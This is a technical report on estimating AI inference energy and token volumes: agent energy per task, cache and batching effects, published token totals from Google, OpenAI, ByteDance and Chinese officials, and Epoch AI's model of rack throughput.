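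The AI chips accounted for 56% of that power, the processors for 24%, memory for 1%, and fans, power conversion and other parts for the rest. Across all the experiments, measuring only the AI chips left out 41–45% of the server's energy. For the agent, this is partly because it spends time running tools. Almost half of its tool calls were shell commands, which often start programs or run tests. During tool calls, the chips' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, while the processors kept working. The chips' share of power would differ on a server with weaker processors or more chips, but it is close to the ratio in Google's fleet.

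The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules the same server used when handling 16 chat requests a second. This ratio is easy to misuse because it combines the effect of running without batching with the effects of agent tasks. Solving one mathematics problem at a time took 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the busy server's figure, almost entirely because of the lack of batching. Only the remaining factor of 2 comes from features specific to agents, such as the growing context and the pauses for tools.

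A commercial service batches requests from many agents, and while one agent waits for its tests to finish, the chips work on requests from others. This removes most of the 63-fold difference in energy per token. At 58.4 joules per token, a task that uses 2,989 kilojoules contains about 51,000 output tokens. At the busy server's 0.92 joules per token, it would use 13 watt-hours instead of 830. That estimate is too low for a real agent because the busy-server test used chat prompts far shorter than an agent's context. It is also for a 27-billion-parameter model, and the models behind commercial coding agents are probably much larger.

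### What re-reading the context costs

How much energy a long context adds depends on what the model has to do with cached input. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, collected the records of one engineer who used Claude Code for ten weeks, from June to August 2026. The engineer made 752 requests in 42 sessions, and the agent processed 0.99 billion tokens. Cached reads made up 94.8% of these tokens, new text stored for reuse 4.9%, and output only 0.4%, so the model re-read about 260 tokens for every one it wrote. Over a long session, the cached text per call grew from about 70,000 tokens to 372,000. Within a single task it grew only 1.4-fold, so most of the context that a task re-reads comes from earlier tasks.

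The token counts come from billing records, but the energy figures are model estimates. Vartziotis and colleagues compare EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that considers only output tokens and response time, with their own formula, which can treat cached input in three ways. Their typical request has 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. Rereading the input and earlier output for each output token takes about 60 million token reads (389 × 154,159, plus a relatively small number for the output). A chat query with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens takes about 195,000 reads, roughly 1/300 as many.

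| Treatment of cached input | Typical request (Wh) | All ten weeks (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, with all other input (EcoLogits) | 0.71 | 9.9 |
| Free | 0.66 | 37 |
| Re-read for each output token | 11.5 | 248 |
| Processed again as new input | 30.1 | 456 |

The "free" and EcoLogits rows nearly agree for the typical request but differ by a factor of almost four in the total, because some calls bring in large amounts of new text, which EcoLogits leaves out. New text averages about 13,000 tokens per call, compared with 804 in the typical request.

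The re-reading row describes the hardware most realistically, but nobody has validated either estimator against metered energy on requests with long cached contexts. Vartziotis and colleagues calibrated theirs on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using requests of 500 tokens in and 500 out. About 90% of the estimate comes from the reads of the context, where the formula is furthest from its calibration. They also timed three open models and found that the time per output token rises almost linearly with context length, which supports the shape of the formula but doesn't establish how much energy each read takes. On one interpretation, the formula uses up to six times as much energy per bit as an H100 needs to stream data from memory. Using the H100's figure instead cuts the estimate by a factor of 3.2.

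The estimate also depends on a guess about the size of the models, which gives a range of 105 to 585 kilowatt-hours around the central 248. Combining the smallest models with the H100's energy per bit gives 33 kilowatt-hours. The EcoLogits figure of 10 is almost certainly too low, since it leaves out work the chips must do, and 248 is towards the high end of the plausible range. Dividing 33 to 248 kilowatt-hours by the 746 requests for work that led to at least one call gives 44 to 330 watt-hours per request.

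### A formula for prefill, decode and caching

The SIMPLE law is easier to apply than either estimator. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues derived it by counting the calculations and memory reads in each stage, then fitted four coefficients to measurements of 13 open models on an H100. With *I* for all input tokens, *K* for the cached ones and *O* for output tokens, the energy of a request is

*E = θ₁d²L(I − K) + θ₂dLR(IO + O²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃dL)O*

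The first term is prefill, which applies only to new input. The second is reading the cache during decode, and the third is the fixed work of writing each token. The model's design enters through *d* (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), *L* (how many layers of calculation it has) and *R* (the size of its cache relative to an uncompressed one). For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *d* is 4,096, *L* is 32 and *R* is a quarter, which gives

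*joules = 0.0178 × new input + 0.0000341 × (all input × output + output²/2) + 0.0246 × output*

To see what this means for agents, they apply the formula to production data that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median Copilot agent request has 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them from the cache, and 247 output tokens.

| Request (247 output tokens) | Prefill (J) | Cache reads (J) | Fixed work (J) | Total (J) |
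|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 new input tokens | 89 | 43 | 6 | 138 |
| 68,000 input tokens, no caching | 1,208 | 574 | 6 | 1,788 |
| 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 cached | 89 | 574 | 6 | 669 |

Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy but doesn't reduce the cache reads, so the agent request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as one with only the 5,000 new tokens. Median chat requests in the same data have 750 to 1,050 input tokens and 80 to 105 output tokens. For a chat request with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the formula gives 24 joules, so the cached agent request takes 28 times as much energy.

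The formula also shows why analysts can't agree on a fixed discount for cached input, because the energy saved depends on output length and model width. In Llama 3.1 8B, each cached token takes 0.0000341 joules for every output token. A cached token therefore takes about 32% of the energy of a new one with 247 output tokens, and about 9% with 50. The share also falls in wider models, because prefill energy grows with the square of *d*, while the energy of cache reads grows only in proportion to *d*. For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, the formula gives about 11% at 247 output tokens, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model measured had 9 billion parameters. Vartziotis and colleagues' formula implies about 28% for their typical request.

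The SIMPLE law's average error is 12% on the data used to fit it and 13% on models left out of the fit. But the measurements stop at 4,096 input tokens, and the Copilot median is 17 times longer. They cover only the AI chip and only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest current models do not. Long inputs also limit batch size. At 68,000 tokens, one request's cache in Llama 3.1 8B takes almost 9 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for about seven such requests beside the model. With so few requests sharing the parameters, the fixed work per token should take more energy than the formula predicts.

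A common shortcut is to estimate energy from token prices. In *AgentDecarbonizer*, Yan, Li and Liu (2026) assume that cached input takes 10% of the energy of new input and output takes six times as much, because OpenAI prices them that way. They scale these ratios using an outside estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out. Applied to Vartziotis and colleagues' typical request, their rates give 33 watt-hours, more than the 30.1 that results from processing the whole context again. The discount for cached input is reasonable, and the error more likely comes from the 33.8 watt-hour estimate. If that estimate includes hidden reasoning that the 1,500 output tokens leave out, every rate derived from it is too high. At the same rates, a set of 60 everyday agent tasks emits 6.6 kilograms of CO₂ on California's grid, which is roughly 530 watt-hours per task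 at the grid's average carbon intensity for 2025.

### How many tokens a task will take

All these methods need a token count, and agents are bad at predicting their own. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. Separately, each model inspected the code and estimated how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. Some models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

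Token use also varies between runs of the same task. Across the four runs, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Expert ratings of how long a professional would need for each task help only a little in predicting token use. Average use rises with difficulty, but 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. A forecaster therefore can't confidently convert human hours into tokens for a single job.

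Token use is still hard to forecast with newer models. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, collected 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4, and trained a separate program to forecast token use. Before a task began, the program was on average slightly worse than the best existing method. Once the agent had made some calls, the program's errors were 28% smaller than those of the best existing method, so a lot of the useful information appears only during the run. Ranges that the agents gave with 90% confidence contained the true figure 53% of the time.

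Random variation between runs matters less for a forecast of total demand than for someone paying for a single task, because it averages out over millions of tasks. The bias in agents' own estimates doesn't average out, so a forecaster should take the mean from logs of finished tasks instead.

### Agents per megawatt

Another approach measures how many agents a given amount of power can keep working, instead of counting tokens. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced such a measure, agents per megawatt. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions on a system and adds simulated agents until the responses become too slow. At the lowest service level, three-quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must begin to receive output within ten seconds. The highest level requires 180 tokens a second. The test allows batching, caching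 and other methods that commercial services use, so it is a useful check on measurements from an idle server.

NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 rack of 72 chips at 30 tokens a second, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model. That is 16 watts per agent. Its older H200 chips manage 2,600, or 385 watts per agent. To turn such a figure into energy, multiply by the time a task takes and correct for the equipment that the measurement leaves out:

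*Wh per task = (1,000,000 ÷ agents per megawatt) × hours per task × (total power ÷ chip power)*

For an agent that works for 35 minutes, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the GB300 figure gives 9.6 watt-hours for the chips. Multiplying by 1.7 to include the other equipment and the building gives about 16 watt-hours. An agent on a far larger model may therefore use a fiftieth of the energy that the 27-billion-parameter model used when running alone on a server.

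The number is probably too low for a real service. The recorded sessions average about 27,000 input tokens per request, far below the median of 142,000 that SemiAnalysis found in Claude Code. The power reading covers only the AI chips and their memory, and the test assumes that the system is always full. The number also depends on the required speed. Forkast, a news site, reports that the same rack supports 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second instead of 30, which works out to 11 watts each. The gap between GB300 and H200 is not purely due to hardware, since Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300 test and Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself.

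Figures per megawatt also go out of date quickly. NVIDIA says its next rack, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on SemiAnalysis's agent workload at 160 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result. Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result from agents per megawatt to total tokens per second per megawatt. Those totals include cached input, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate a task's energy without knowing how many tokens of each kind the task uses.

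Side by side, the estimates for one agent task look like this:

| Estimate | Wh per task | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, one software bug | 830 | one agent had the server to itself |
| Yan and colleagues, one everyday task | about 530 | starting figure probably too high |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, one request for work | 44 to 330 | no validation on long contexts |
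| EcoLogits, same requests | 13 | ignores all input |
| Agents per megawatt, 35 minutes on a GB300 | about 16 | short contexts, full system |

The rows cover different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show which method is right. For a coding task on a busy commercial service in 2026, a defensible range is 20 to 300 watt-hours, roughly the energy used by 70 to 1,000 ordinary chat answers.

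### Choices that an estimate has to state

**Cached input.** An estimate requires the share of input that comes from the cache and the energy of a cached token relative to a new one. The share is usually high. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports 97.1% for the agent that helped run the study, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 99.3% with Anthropic's Opus model and 86.4% with an open model on a company's own servers. But caching can fail without the user noticing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), one combination of agent, model and hosting company read only 2–11% of its input from the cache, while other agents on the same service read 92–98%. The job cost 23 times as much with that combination as with the cheapest agent. The estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues leaves out the energy used to store the cache between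 requests, for instance while an agent waits for a tool.

**Batching.** As with chat queries, an estimate should state how many requests share the hardware, but the size of the correction depends on the context. It was a factor of 32 for Luo and colleagues' mathematics problems. In Vartziotis and colleagues' formula, reducing the batch from 64 requests to 4 raises the total by only 13%, because most of the energy comes from each request reading its own cache and batch size affects only the energy of the server's other parts. Long contexts also limit the batch. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a context of 154,000 tokens fills about 20 gigabytes, so three would fit on an H100. Newer designs compress the cache further or move parts of it to cheaper memory.

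In SemiAnalysis's data, 44% of sessions include subagents, and logs can omit most of their token use. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only each subagent's last call, so it showed 6 million tokens when the subagents had used 60 million. Correcting this raised total energy by only about 5%, since most of the missing calls went to Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The increase would have been far larger if the subagents had run on a large model. Logs can also overcount tokens. Claude Code writes several records for one response, each with the full token count, so adding up all the records would have given 2.1 billion tokens instead of 0.99 billion.

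Agents tend to use more tokens when they fail. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks, and Kimi K2 about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 at 100 watt-hours each and fails the other 40 at 150 each. It uses 12,000 watt-hours in total, which is 120 per attempt but 200 per completed task.

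## Counting the tokens that are served

Several companies and the Chinese government publish totals of the tokens that AI models process. A forecaster can compare these totals with estimates of supply, but no two publishers count the same thing. Most totals include both input and output tokens, and the input is usually far larger. Converting a total to output tokens can reduce it by a factor of ten or of several hundred.

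### The published totals

Google publishes one token count for all its products, including Search, and another for its API, which developers and businesses use to call its models from their own software. CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users* quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, as putting the total at 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) that October. By May 2026 it was over 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the API count by quarter: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then over 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion. At 16 to 22 billion a minute, the API made up 22–30% of the total in May 2026, so most of Google's tokens came from its own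 products.

Microsoft last gave a total for the year to June 2025, when Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, served over 500 trillion tokens. Since then its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has reported the number of large customers instead. In April 2026, over 300 customers were on track to use a trillion tokens each that year (Microsoft, 2026), and by July, four times as many customers were using tokens at that rate as a year earlier. Such a count gives only a minimum for total tokens served. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that nearly 500 Google customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in a year, and more than 2,000 had passed 100 billion. Together they account for at least 650 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Google's API handled in those twelve months.

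OpenAI (2025) reported that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, and the figure had reached 15 billion by spring 2026. This figure excludes ChatGPT, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* compares the 6 billion with Google's total for all products. OpenAI's API was processing about 260 trillion tokens a month, a fifth of Google's 1.3 quadrillion. The closer comparison is with Google's API, which was processing 7 billion tokens a minute.

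ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reports that daily token use of its Doubao models rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to 180 trillion in June 2026, passing 120 trillion at the start of April (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). China's total rose from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026 (人民网 [People's Daily Online], 2026, *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲*). By June it was above 500 trillion (人民日报 [People's Daily], 2026, *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿*).

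The most recent figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. 宋 (2026) used its data to count 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 November 2026 (*是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*).

To compare growth over different periods, convert each to a yearly factor:

*growth per year = (later total ÷ earlier total)^(12 ÷ months between them)*

Google's broad count rose 3.27-fold in ten months, which makes 3.27^1.2, or 4.1-fold a year.

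| Count | Earlier total | Latest total | Latest, tokens per second | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 980 trillion a month, July 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 4.1× |
| Google, API | 7 billion a minute, Q3 2025 | 32 billion a minute, Q3 2026 | 530 million | 4.6× |
| OpenAI, API | 6 billion a minute, October 2025 | 15 billion a minute, spring 2026 | 250 million | about 6× |
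| Microsoft, Foundry | not stated | 500 trillion in the year to June 2025 | 16 million | over 7×, to June 2025 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 120 billion a day, May 2024 | 180 trillion a day, June 2026 | 2.1 billion | 33× |
| China, official | 100 billion a day, early 2024 | 140 trillion a day, March 2026 | 1.6 billion | 28× |
| China, official | 140 trillion a day, March 2026 | 500 trillion a day, June 2026 | 5.8 billion | see below |
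| OpenRouter | not stated | 252 trillion a week, November 2026 | 420 million | not comparable |

Much of the spread in growth rates comes from the starting point. The Chinese series begin when the services barely existed, and growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to the next year's growth. Doubao grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), but its rise from 120 to 180 trillion between April and June works out to about 6-fold a year. Google's broad count grew over 20-fold in the year to October 2025, but more recent rates outside the Chinese national total cluster around 4- to 6-fold a year. A single week's growth is too short a basis for an annual rate. The 20% weekly rise that 宋 reports for OpenRouter would compound to 13,000-fold over a year.

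The Chinese national total rose from 140 to 500 trillion tokens a day in three months, probably because officials widened their count, though use certainly grew as well. The total had grown 40% in the previous quarter, according to the national statistics bureau. In early April, Doubao's own count was already 86% of the national total for March, which would leave very little for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. In June it was 36%. Chinese figures can vary widely depending on what they include. 证券时报 also cites 1,944 trillion tokens for all large-model use on Chinese public clouds in 2025, or about 5 trillion a day, while the official daily figure at the end of that year was around 100 trillion.

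### Epoch AI's stand-ins for demand

Nobody publishes token demand, so Epoch AI used three stand-ins in May 2026. The first is Google's broad count, 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for each output token, which gives about 130 million output tokens a second.

The second is an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI puts the growth of both at around tenfold a year, but Google's recent figures don't support that rate. They rose 3.3-fold from July 2025 to May 2026, so growth over the year to May 2026 would be tenfold only if the count had tripled between May and July 2025. The cross-provider total may be incomplete, since the official Chinese figure for June is larger on its own and Doubao passed Google's broad count in the spring.

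The third takes the heaviest users, software engineers, and supposes that all of them worked like those at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. The calculation goes like this:

1. There are about 30 million software engineers, of whom 47% used AI daily in a mid-2025 survey. That makes 14.1 million.
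2. Meta's average is 60 trillion ÷ 85,000 ÷ 30 days, or 23.5 million tokens per person per day. At 25 input tokens for each output token, 0.9 million of these are output.
3. For Apple, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the input is cached. At Claude Opus 4.7's list prices ($5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 cached, $25 output), a million output tokens and the 25 million input tokens that go with them cost $60, so $300 buys 5 million. At Kimi K2.6's prices ($0.95, $0.16 and $4), it buys 25 million.
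4. Multiplying by 14.1 million engineers and dividing by 86,400 seconds gives 150 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate and 4.1 billion at the top of Apple's.

Epoch AI's published range of 200 million to 4 billion is therefore sound, apart from generous rounding at the low end, but it depends heavily on the 25:1 ratio. The next table repeats the calculation at 128:1, the ratio for the longest request Epoch AI considers, and at the proportions in Vartziotis and colleagues' Claude Code records (about 260 cached and 13 new input tokens for each output token).

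| Use per engineer | 25:1 | 128:1 | 273:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's average employee | 150 million | 30 million | 14 million |
| Apple's limit, Opus prices | 820 million | 240 million | 220 million |
| Apple's limit, Kimi prices | 4.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 850 million |

The range is now almost 300-fold, not counting uncertainty about the number of engineers, which Epoch AI says could be 20 to 50 million. Fewer output tokens don't mean proportionally less computing, since each one now comes with a longer context to read. But demand and supply estimates have to assume the same ratio of input to output tokens. Epoch AI converted demand at 25:1, then compared it with the 500 million tokens a second that the world's newest Nvidia chips could serve at 128:1. At matching ratios, the top of the demand range is about twice that supply instead of eight times.

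The upper end also implies implausibly high spending. If 14.1 million engineers each spent $300 a day, they would spend $1.5 trillion a year, while Microsoft's whole AI business was running at $37 billion a year in April 2026. Apple's $300 is a limit, and few people anywhere reach their limits. Meta's figure measures actual use, although it averages engineers with everyone else. Even at that rate, usage by 14.1 million engineers would cost about $280 billion a year at Opus prices. I read the Apple rows as a ceiling and Meta's as a generous estimate of what a typical engineer outside the big technology firms uses.

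### What inflates or distorts a token count

Adding input to output distorts token counts the most. American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman put the world average at about 100,000 tokens per person per month. Google's broad count alone comes to about 390,000, and Exponential View's total to 1.6 million. Altman did not define his figure, but if it counts only output, it is roughly consistent with Exponential View's total, which implies 60,000 to 180,000 output tokens at input-to-output ratios between 8:1 and 25:1.

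Cached reads are counted again on every call. An agent that holds 150,000 tokens of context and calls the model 100 times adds 15 million tokens to the total, though it may have written fewer than 50,000. Providers charge little for cached reads, so users have little financial reason to limit them. Tencent's Hy4 flash model, for example, costs 0.5 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones.

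AI-written search summaries, by contrast, are short and often unrequested. Google shows them to people who typed an ordinary search, and each one adds to the broad count. When Google extends the feature to more countries, the count jumps even though nobody has decided to use AI more. The API count avoids this problem, so it is the better of Google's two series for tracking deliberate use.

Some companies have rewarded token use for its own sake. OpenAI has a leaderboard of its employees' token use, and Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the leader uses about 100 billion tokens a month, as much as 140 average Meta employees. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI's Top Token Spender Burns 100 Billion a Month* (2026) mentions a screenshot showing 603 billion in 30 days. It adds that Amazon has shut down its own leaderboard and that Uber reportedly set caps after its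 chief operating officer found the spending harder to justify. Such heavy users hardly affect a world total, since even 603 billion tokens is about 0.04% of what Google's API handles in a month. But they do affect the third stand-in, which assumes that everyone uses tokens the way a few technology firms do. If staff at those firms are using extra tokens to rank higher, extrapolating from them assumes that 14 million engineers do the same.

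Missing subagent calls have the opposite effect. A provider's total includes those calls because the provider served them, but a forecast built from users' logs may leave most of them out, as the main log did in Vartziotis and colleagues' study.

The computation needed for each token also depends on the size of the model. Hy4 flash uses 12 billion of its parameters to write each token, while Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, so a Hy4 flash token takes much less work. OpenRouter's busiest model in late November was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, with 100 trillion tokens, and the four busiest "flash" models, which are designed to be cheap, made up 60% of all traffic. Google's mix is also changing. Since 9 October 2026, free users of its Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app.

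OpenRouter's traffic is also biased because it serves developers who shop around. 宋 reports that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones that week, but the comparison covers only the nine models on the leaderboard, which account for 71% of traffic. American companies sell most of their tokens directly. At 15 billion tokens a minute, OpenAI's API would handle about 150 trillion a week, ten times the 14 trillion that 宋 found for American models on OpenRouter.

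### Checking against revenue and compute spending

Revenue is a useful check because companies define it consistently and have it audited. Microsoft's AI revenue grew 123% in the year to April 2026, and in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella reports that Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to September. Both grew more slowly than any token series in the table, partly because the price of a token of given quality keeps falling and partly because cached tokens bring in little revenue.

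Revenue can overstate or understate use. It misses free use, which is large. The Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, and Google doesn't say how many pay. A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer uses it once or all day. Revenue can also rise with no change in use, as when GitHub began charging its Copilot customers by consumption in 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that higher revenue per token helped Foundry in the latest quarter, so its tokens may have grown less than its revenue. Where demand exceeds supply, as Hood says it does at Microsoft, revenue reflects only what the company could serve.

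Spending on compute is closer to the physical work. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI's API tokens had been growing about 6-fold, probably because each dollar was producing more tokens and the API was taking a larger share of the company's computing. Spending figures can't separate these two causes. They also include training and research, so a large training run looks the same as a surge in customers, and they miss improvements in efficiency, which let a company serve more tokens on the same budget.

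In China, token use has grown much faster than the physical resources behind it. The National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) article *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reports that daily tokens rose a thousandfold in two years, while electricity use by the country's internet data services rose a little over 40% in the latest year. Most of that electricity runs ordinary computing, which hides the growth in AI. Even so, the computing work done to serve tokens can't have grown anything like a thousandfold.

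### From a headline to output tokens of a stated size

The aim is a figure such as "two million output tokens a second from a model the size of Kimi K2.6". Hy4 flash is a good worked example because Tencent publishes its size.

1. Convert the headline to tokens per second. Hy4 flash processed 26.6 trillion tokens in the last week of November. Dividing by 604,800 seconds gives 44 million.
2. Write down what the total includes: which products, which dates, whether input and cached reads are in it, and whether it contains images or video. ByteDance's does include video generation, whose tokens have no fixed relation to words. If the publisher gives no definition, work through both readings.
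3. Choose an input-to-output ratio for each kind of use, and divide that part of the total by the ratio plus one. OpenRouter's average request has about 6,000 input and 800 output tokens, or 7.5:1, according to Epoch AI. That leaves 44 ÷ 8.5 = 5.2 million output tokens a second.
4. Scale to the reference model. Hy4 flash uses 12 billion parameters per token against Kimi K2.6's 32 billion, so the figure becomes 5.2 × 12/32 = 1.9 million. This ignores the cost of reading the cache, so it works best for short requests. For a closed model, use prices, corrected for profit. GPT-5.5's output costs 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, but Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price and that Kimi's owner keeps almost nothing, which would make the cost ratio about 3.75.
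5. Repeat with a different plausible ratio and report the range. At 25:1, typical of coding agents, the answer is 0.6 million. Always state the ratio beside the result, because a supply estimate for 7.5:1 requests can't be compared with demand at 25:1.
6. For a growth rate, do all of this at both dates. Suppose headline tokens rise fourfold while the ratio moves from 7.5:1 to 25:1 as agents take over. Output tokens then rise by 4 × 8.5/26, which is only 1.3-fold.

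## Estimating how many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 racks could produce if they all ran the model Kimi K2.6, which can't be learned from counts of tokens served. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, each linking 72 chips. Together they held roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, or 150,000 to 7 million a month for each person on Earth.

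That 40-fold range comes entirely from differences in input length. Epoch AI modelled requests of 8,000 input tokens for general use, 25,000 for a typical coding agent and 128,000 for a long agent session, each with 1,000 tokens of output. It also required every user to get at least 35 output tokens a second, about the speed of Kimi's own service.

### Computing time and memory time

For each stage of a request, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move the data. Chips can do both at once, so the stage lasts as long as the slower of the two. With *B* for the number of users that a rack serves together, the formulas are

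*computing time = B × tokens × (2 × active parameters ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations ÷ 8-bit speed)*

*attention operations = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context × heads × layers*

*memory time = steps × (size of parameters + B × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth*

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, 32 billion of Kimi's trillion. Each one takes a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2. Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so it takes more operations as the context (the number of earlier tokens) grows. *d_k* and *d_v* are the lengths of the lists of numbers attention uses (128 each), and Kimi has 64 parallel attention "heads" in each of 61 layers. In decode, Kimi works directly on a compressed cache with lists of 512 numbers, so attention takes four times as many operations for the same context. The cache takes up 576 bytes per layer for every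 token of context.

Here is the calculation for 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens on a GB200 rack, which does 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and half as many 8-bit ones:

1. Prefill, computing. Applying the parameters to 8,000 tokens takes 0.71 milliseconds per user. Attention, with an average context of 4,000 tokens, adds 0.18, for a total of 0.89.
2. Prefill, memory. The rack loads 500 gigabytes of parameters once, in 0.87 milliseconds. Writing each user's cache takes a further 0.0005, which is negligible.
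3. Decode, computing. The 1,000 output tokens take 0.09 milliseconds per user for the parameters and 0.19 for attention, with an average context of 8,500. That makes 0.28.
4. Decode, memory. The rack loads the parameters 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are. Reading the caches adds 0.52 milliseconds per user.

Prefill is therefore limited by computing speed and decode by memory bandwidth.

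Some of the article's intermediate figures disagree with these. It gives the decode computing time as 0.3*B* milliseconds in one place and 0.5*B* in another. The recalculation supports 0.3*B*, but as the time for all 1,000 steps, whereas the article gives it for a single step. The 0.5 is probably the memory figure from step 4, copied by mistake. The discrepancy affects the batch size at which adding users stops helping, which is about 870 in the article and about 1,340 with the recalculated figures. The article also gives a rack's output before calibration as both 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second. The first fits better with its total of 36 billion for all racks.

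### From the formulas to a working rack

During decode, the processors are mostly idle because they are waiting for memory. Operators use the spare time to start processing the next batch of prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. With 1,000 users on a GB200 rack, prefill takes 889 milliseconds and decode takes 1,387. Running them one after the other produces 439,000 tokens a second. If they overlapped perfectly, the cycle would take 1,387 milliseconds and output would rise to 721,000 tokens a second.

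Speculative decoding eases the memory limit. A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single step, so it loads its parameters once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a fixed batch size but raises total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The benefit is smaller in very large batches, where arithmetic soon becomes the limit.

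Real racks run below their rated speeds, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX data. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. In the best fit, chips achieve 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each output token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with one another, which the formulas leave out.

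Applying those corrections to the 8,000-token request gives the following:

1. Computing takes 0.89 + 0.28 = 1.17 milliseconds per user, which becomes 1.79 at 65% efficiency.
2. Loading the parameters takes 2.9 seconds at 30% efficiency, and reading the caches takes 1.73 milliseconds per user.
3. The delays add 5 seconds.
4. At 35 tokens a second, a user waits 28.6 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Subtracting 2.9 and 5 leaves 20.7 seconds for reading caches, enough for about 12,000 users.
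5. 12,000 users at 35 tokens a second make about 420,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figure is 400,000.

The next table repeats this for all three request lengths and adds up the 48,000 racks.

| Input tokens | Computing per user, before corrections (ms) | Cache reads per user, before corrections (ms) | Output of a GB200 rack (tokens/s) | All racks, recalculated | All racks, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
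| 8,000 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 419,000 | 20.1 billion | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 4.61 | 1.56 | 116,000 | 6.1 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 59.8 | 7.84 | 9,000 | 0.52 billion | 500 million |

The totals match, but that doesn't confirm every part of the model. The recalculated total is too low because it leaves out speculative decoding, and too high because it assumes that prefill and decode overlap perfectly, so these errors offset each other to some extent.

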